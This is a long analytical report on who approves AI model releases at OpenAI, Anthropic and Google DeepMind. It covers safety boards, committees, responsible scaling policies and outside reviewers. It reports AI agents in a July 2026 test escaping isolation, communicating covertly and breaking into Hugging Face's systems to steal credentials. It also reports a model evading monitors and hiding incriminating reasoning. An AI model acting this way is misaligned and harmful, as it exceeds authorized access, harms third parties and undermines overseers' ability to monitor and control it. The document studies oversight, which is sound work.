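Both disputes were about whether the safety board's review applied at all. The board did not review a model, object and get overruled in either case. An approval right is weak if the people who want to launch can also decide which launches need approval.

It may have been reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed its own review, since the board had already reviewed GPT-4. A full review of every small update would waste time and encourage people to look for ways around the process, so a company needs some procedure for exemptions. Lawyers can interpret an agreement between two companies, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an updated model has dangerous new abilities. The safety board was the obvious body to answer that technical question.

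SUBSAFE avoids this problem by defining in advance what its rules cover and having offices outside the program decide on exceptions. OpenAI and Microsoft could likewise have required the safety board's written approval for every exemption. Murati could then have looked for that approval instead of comparing two colleagues' accounts of a conversation.

Written exemptions would not have solved the problem in India, where Microsoft reportedly proceeded without clearance. By October 2023, OpenAI was sharing the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft and nobody else outside the company. If Microsoft already had GPT-4's weights in 2022, it could run the model on its own computers whatever OpenAI advised. The safety board would have needed practical control over the release, such as a system that would not connect a model to Bing until the board approved it.

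A skipped review is also harder to notice than a rejected objection, because it may leave no minutes or dissenting opinion. As with the Osprey's missing risk acceptances, someone outside the program has to look for skipped reviews. At OpenAI or Microsoft, that would have meant regularly comparing the models in use with the safety board's approvals.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors, which was separate from the joint safety board, oversaw the company and could dismiss Altman. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that the nonprofit's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed.

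The directors apparently learned of the Indian release by chance. According to Madhyamam, someone told McCauley about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft had not disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Altman's silence was therefore a serious omission only if he knew about the test by the time of the meeting. Windows Central implies that he did by reporting that he attended without sharing the information. It adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, though it is unclear which ones.

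Helen Toner, another former director, had said in 2024 that the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's launch and found out about it on Twitter, according to Fast Company Middle East. That launch did not need the safety board's approval, but the example shows that the directors could not count on hearing about releases in time to ask questions.

Toner's deposition also cast some doubt on the value of a completed review. She compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge. This was an improvement from a low starting point, so even if Microsoft had waited for the board in 2022, the review might have missed important problems.

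It is less clear when the directors learned of the disputed exemption. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, supplied the documentation behind the decision to remove Altman. Those papers may have included Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, but the trial coverage does not establish this.

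### Altman's removal and return

The directors voted to remove Altman on November 16, 2023, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. McCauley told the court that their concerns included complaints from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

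The two disputes fit this pattern, since both raised doubts about whether Altman was telling colleagues what they needed to know. But the directors had broader grievances, and the testimony does not single out either dispute as the reason for his removal. Toner's 2024 list also included Altman's failure to tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in companies building on OpenAI's models. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

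Altman returned as chief executive within days of his removal, after more than 750 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft. McCauley resigned, and Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety. Murati, who served briefly as interim chief executive, privately supported the removal but also communicated with Altman about his possible return. Her conflicting positions are a reason to treat her general views of Altman with some care, though her account of checking with Kwon is specific.

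The directors had used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and it failed partly because employees could move to Microsoft, the partner that had bypassed the safety board. Dismissal is also a blunt way to enforce a release procedure. If the directors had been able to hold back a single model until the safety board approved it in writing, they could have responded to a missed review without risking the whole company, though they would still have needed to know about the release in advance.

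### How the trial ended

On May 18, 2026, the nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, KTVU reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk's claims for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment failed because they were filed after the statute of limitations had expired. The court did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or whether OpenAI's safety practice was adequate.

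## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. It began as an advisory board, but by late 2025 it could hold back a model's release under agreements with two state attorneys general. Its chair has since testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the committee.

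### How the committee gained its power

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board of directors. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original members (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety practices within 90 days. That August OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board and the committee.

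In September 2024 the committee became an independent oversight body with Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI's executives would brief them on the safety tests for major releases. The committee could now delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, but it held this authority "along with the full board", which still included Altman. It was unclear whether the committee could act alone.

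OpenAI then wanted to reorganize its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. The change would make it easier to raise money. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, could object to the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to, in return for a list of commitments.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI writes those thresholds, so without the committee's power to override them, the company could clear a dangerous model by setting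 lenient ones. Delaware obtained a matching commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main change was that those powers became harder for OpenAI to take away. The nonprofit must now notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. A California court will settle disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

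OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the agreement does not define "safety and security". It is also unclear whether every major model needs the committee's approval or whether a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays", which sounds weaker than refusing consent. The agreement describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice, but outsiders cannot tell what that practice was.

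### Two boards with mostly the same members

The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. On safety and security issues, these directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

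The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Kolter may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. This should help with one problem from 2023, when the nonprofit's directors learned about releases by chance. But the rule does not give Kolter a right to see information that executives keep from the company's directors.

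In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. The campaign counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. A delayed model could affect D'Angelo's own business, though this doesn't show that D'Angelo has been lenient with OpenAI.

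The Navy's submarine safety office had a similar overlap in 2002, but it could rely on a separate technical authority. At OpenAI, the only comparable separation was Kolter's position.

The nonprofit also has money at stake. It owned about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that the prospect of these extra shares could bias the committee toward speed. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, so the temptation is weaker than that of a manager's bonus, but even a director who serves only the nonprofit has a financial reason to want the company to grow.

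The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and from 2017 to 2021 led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. He also joined the committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

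This appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two directors outside the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 and so exclude a newcomer like Christiano. But the purpose was presumably to have another director without duties to the company, and Christiano fits that description.

### The frameworks and the staff who apply them

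OpenAI's staff make the initial decisions, which the committee oversees. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group judges which dangers to test for, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision with oversight from the committee. OpenAI's leaders and the Air Force's Chief of Safety can both reject the advice they receive, but only OpenAI's leaders have to think about customers, competitors and investors, so the committee's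 approval right is an important check.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older framework and points to four differences:

| Issue | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
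| A model reaches a Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | They evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | No such role assigned |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The criticism is fair on these points, but OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also adds risk levels for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over a model, and OpenAI continued to apply the older document alongside it. The problem is that OpenAI faces state penalties for breaking the newer framework, while several of the company's stronger promises appear only in the older one.

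The older framework was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but the April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026. It did not mention the company's new structure or the committee's power to require safety measures. It also did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level.

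### The two requested delays

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which had delayed models too. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

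This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. Two formal requests in about two years suggest that the committee is more active than the Navy's ship inspection board, which almost never opposed a delivery. The informal delays are also encouraging because they indicate that OpenAI was willing to hold a model until the committee had the information it wanted.

Kolter did not identify the models or explain the delays, so it is hard to tell how much the committee asked of the company. Executives may not have pushed back because they accepted its authority, or because it asked only for short delays that mattered little to the company. In the known cases, the committee never refused a release that the company's leadership was determined to make, which would be a much harder test. Kolter also had some interest in describing the committee's work favorably, though he testified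 under oath.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models had fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. It ran many copies of them as agents, which can use software and work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and mostly isolated from one another.

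Instead, the agents found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. They were largely looking for answers to their test problems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. They took internal passwords and keys from Hugging Face and copied some of its private code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

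People at OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, as well as forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | Security responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
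| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's models |

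The decision to resume testing in July looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. The people handling the crash saw a broken service and several security flaws, which they fixed, but they did not know that agents had been coordinating for weeks. As with Ajax, different people held different parts of the evidence, and nobody with the power to stop the tests had put them together. The June advice is harder to defend, because by then responders had connected the suspicious activity to the evaluation.

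OpenAI has not publicly named the people who gave that advice or approved the restart. It acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already used this system on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not turned it on for these tests.

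### What the committee knew

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. The committee's first known role came after those warnings, when an OpenAI spokesperson said on July 24 that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's summary of that review, published on August 26, does not mention the committee. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

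The committee might not have heard about the main model through its normal reviews. That model was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it, so there was no launch for the committee to approve.

The agreements give the committee oversight of model development as well as deployment, but its power to stop a dangerous test is less certain. The strongest measure listed in the California agreement is halting a release. The committee's approval right may also cover training and internal tests, but that depends on the unpublished contract. If it does not, the committee would have had to persuade executives to stop the test, even if it had known everything in June.

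Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As in SUBSAFE, those who want to continue bear the burden of proof, which is a considerable improvement on the June advice. Requiring staff to tell the committee about serious alerts would also help. The committee meets only occasionally, so it cannot respond within 30 minutes, but it can ask why the same problem keeps returning.

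### The training pause and the release of Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept its largest planned training run on hold.

While the company was making these changes, it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and it informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It compared this to the steps it had taken in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

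OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI had some good evidence for releasing Astra. In tests based on the break-in, Astra never tried to attack forbidden systems, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

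But Astra was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. This weakened a safeguard that OpenAI was relying on more heavily after the break-in. On September 9 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a detailed account of the model's testing, to explain that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings.

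The committee exists to make judgments such as whether better behavior in tests made up for weaker monitoring. It may well have reviewed and approved the model, since the agreements gave it that right. But neither OpenAI's September 1 announcement nor its safety overview mentions the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether its members approved the release, attached conditions or disagreed.

The standard OpenAI applied was also a problem, because the company had not yet added safeguards for Critical models to its framework, although on August 18 it had promised an update. It therefore worked out what Astra needed while preparing to release it. Not For Private Gain argues that this defeats the purpose of a framework. OpenAI could reply that nobody can write detailed rules for a capability before seeing it, and some of its requirements did respond to lessons from July. Even so, SUBSAFE's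 inspectors check a submarine against requirements that the builder already knows. If a company sets the requirements under launch pressure, its reviewers need more independence.

OpenAI did introduce a useful check on its own use of models. Astra models now had to pass safety tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them widely available to its staff as coding agents. OpenAI has not made clear who can waive a failed test or whether the committee hears about it.

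In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model it has already built. It is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because it is unclear whether the committee or the executives made the decision.

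### Can part-time directors do the job?

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the resources to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run the organization. At that point it had not yet appointed a chief executive.

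OpenAI mainly answers that the company does the safety work. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The company's engineers are well placed to test its models, because they know them best and have the computing power, but the committee has to judge whether the tests are good enough. If it relies entirely on the company's staff to make that judgment, it is in much the same position as the Navy's explosives board, which reviews data supplied by the program.

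Part-time membership is less of a problem in itself. Members of the Navy's explosives board also have other jobs, but specialist panels support them, and a few full-time analysts could do the same for OpenAI's committee. The California agreement already entitles the nonprofit to the staff and resources it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors could therefore insist on more help, though most of them also sit on the board of the company they would be asking.

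Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who helped create the campaign, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, provided that the committee could hire staff. He had reason to distrust OpenAI, which had sent him a subpoena during its legal fight with Musk, but he still considered Kolter a good choice. The campaign's later criticism therefore deserves more weight than if it had come from people who opposed the committee from the start.

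Christiano's appointment is OpenAI's strongest response so far. It gives the committee a second technical specialist, who is openly worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. Christiano called these figures subjective and believed that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But Christiano joined after Astra's release and kept a job as a government adviser, so the appointment does little to solve the shortage of time and staff.

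Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing expertise. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's checks from research through external release. The assessors would be especially useful to the committee if they could report to it directly rather than through the executives whose decisions it reviews.

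The committee also needs employees willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press and said their outside contacts were part of their jobs.

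The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss the employees. Either way, the dismissals could have a harmful effect on other employees if they no longer know what they may discuss. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard handled this better, with a plain rule on what it would and would not punish. The committee could ask OpenAI for an equally clear rule, and for a way for employees to contact committee members without a manager's permission.

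The agreements also require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The company had not published the first report by September 2026, a month before the anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover when the committee had delayed a model, what staff had told the committee before the break-in and what resources the committee had. The company could answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets. Even a list of the models the committee delayed, with the reason and length of each delay, would let outsiders judge whether the committee's requests had ever significantly burdened the company.

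## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies decide on releases

OpenAI's committee has a right of approval over releases, backed by agreements with two states. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, executives or internal councils they lead normally decide. Anthropic is unusual in having an independent trust that can choose most of the company's directors, but ordinary releases don't need approval from the trust or the directors.

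### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the catastrophic risks of all its released models and of some that only its staff use. It must also explain whether the benefits justify those risks. The process has four steps:

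1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

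The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. Since the third step requires two people to approve, the officer could presumably hold up a release by refusing. The policy doesn't cover a disagreement between the two or specify who can dismiss the officer. If Amodei can, he might get past a refusal by replacing the officer.

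The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after Amodei and the officer have made it. The Risk Report needs approval from both bodies only if a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An extra check is sensible here because every company could use the same argument to excuse itself. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument has played a major role. If Amodei and the officer do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. The same problem arose in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

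Many models will come out between Risk Reports. If one is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it, but the policy gives the board and the Trust no vote on that analysis. For a riskier model that only staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis after determining that the risk has risen significantly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's review process before internal deployment, but outsiders may still learn about the danger only after employees have been using the model for weeks.

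### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit in decisions such as whether to deploy a system. The law permits this but does not make the directors answerable to the public for it, which is why Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

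The Trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, but it has no power of its own to hold back a model.

In early October the Trust did not have a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven seats. The Trust had filled three of its four, and the other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote against all the Trust's directors if Daniela Amodei and Razavi had supported him. The Trust could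 change this by filling its empty seat.

When the share sale is complete, a company that Anthropic's seven founders control will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Trust keeps its own seats, but its founding agreement is not public, and loops presumes the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. It is unclear whether the founders' new votes would count toward that majority.

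A few people at Anthropic could stop a release that Amodei wanted, but only the Responsible Scaling Officer regularly takes part in the decision, and nobody has publicly tested the power to stop one. A majority of the board could presumably dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. The Trust could replace directors who refused. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

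### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.

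In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might break the rules. This is useful because many worried people are not sure enough to make a formal accusation. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm does not assess whether the decisions were right. After the Nimrod fire, Haddon-Cave criticized British military auditors for the same limitation.

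### How the policy changed in 2026

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026 and then revised the new policy four times in less than five months:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
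|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for it |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
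| 3.4 | July 8 | Required unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and public notice of each redaction |

Anthropic's reason for the February change was competition. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met.

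The change weakened the policy as a restraint, though the competitive argument for it is reasonable. Outsiders can tell when a company breaks a promise to stop, but a promise to explain itself is one it can nearly always keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the reports at least let Anthropic signal, even if it proceeds, that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable. The reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

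Nathan Calvin of Encode also objected to a second document, Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker because it had no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

### Claude Mythos Preview and other cases

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it for defensive cybersecurity. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the restriction gave defenders a chance to fix some of them first.

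The policy probably did not require this decision. Its capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Management therefore appears to have made the choice itself, using the freedom to pause that version 3.1 of the policy had spelled out a few days earlier. The policy assigns deployment decisions to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It is not publicly known whether the board or the Trust influenced this one.

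Amodei later included the delay of Mythos in a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes the company, agreed that the measures were costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. The Mythos decision is good evidence that executives with the final say will sometimes choose caution, but it can't show what would happen if they wanted to release a model and their reviewers did not.

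Other decisions are harder to assess because, in each case, there is no public record of who proposed the restriction or whether anyone objected. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with biological and chemical weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The August 2026 Risk Report covered an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only guess why. That September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

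Outside testers have played a small role in release decisions. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not use them to establish the limit of its abilities. Partly from information that Anthropic supplied, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR's conclusion was advice to the company and the public, and the release did not depend on it.

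### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company considered the models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and thought it very unlikely that severe misalignment across many situations had escaped notice. If it had, Anthropic argued, monitoring and other controls would still have some chance of preventing the harm.

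METR published its assessment on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could read passages that the public could not, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own tests and monitoring.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or on how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring given these doubts and because models are becoming more capable every few months, which makes limited ability the reason most likely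 to stop applying.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outside reader of the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to find out why.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. After the company's comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methods, without changing any conclusions. The veto was still a poor arrangement. For a full external review, Anthropic's own policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. But unless the Trust asks for one, the policy requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI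 research. Anthropic largely decides whether those conditions apply.

Anthropic has responded to earlier criticism by revising its arguments. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to change the public report similarly. Both this review and the October one came after Anthropic had made the decisions they covered.

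In September Amodei also promised embedded evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. METR had begun its October review under the old terms, but its next one, published on November 5, drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, and added that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

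The public got a better-informed opinion from METR but had to take more of it on trust. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

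Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since METR has no power to stop Anthropic. But METR's reviews have publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which counts against his doubts about its independence. METR's position is similar to that of the Pentagon's test office, except that no law makes Anthropic wait for METR's report.

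### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, gives its internal councils a more formal role in releases. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff run early warning tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches an alert level, they prepare a response plan. If it reaches one of the framework's critical levels, they write a safety case, and Google may make the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate.

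The February 2025 version named three bodies that could approve a response plan. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and in 2025 its chairs were the company's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable AI. The third body is a compliance council in Google's trust and safety organization.

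Formally, this is an approval right, and it is clearer than Anthropic's rule because it applies to an individual model. But the chairs were executives of the company that wants to launch the model. The framework does not specify which council makes the final decision, how members vote, or whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind or of Google can overrule them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could stop a release that a chief executive wanted.

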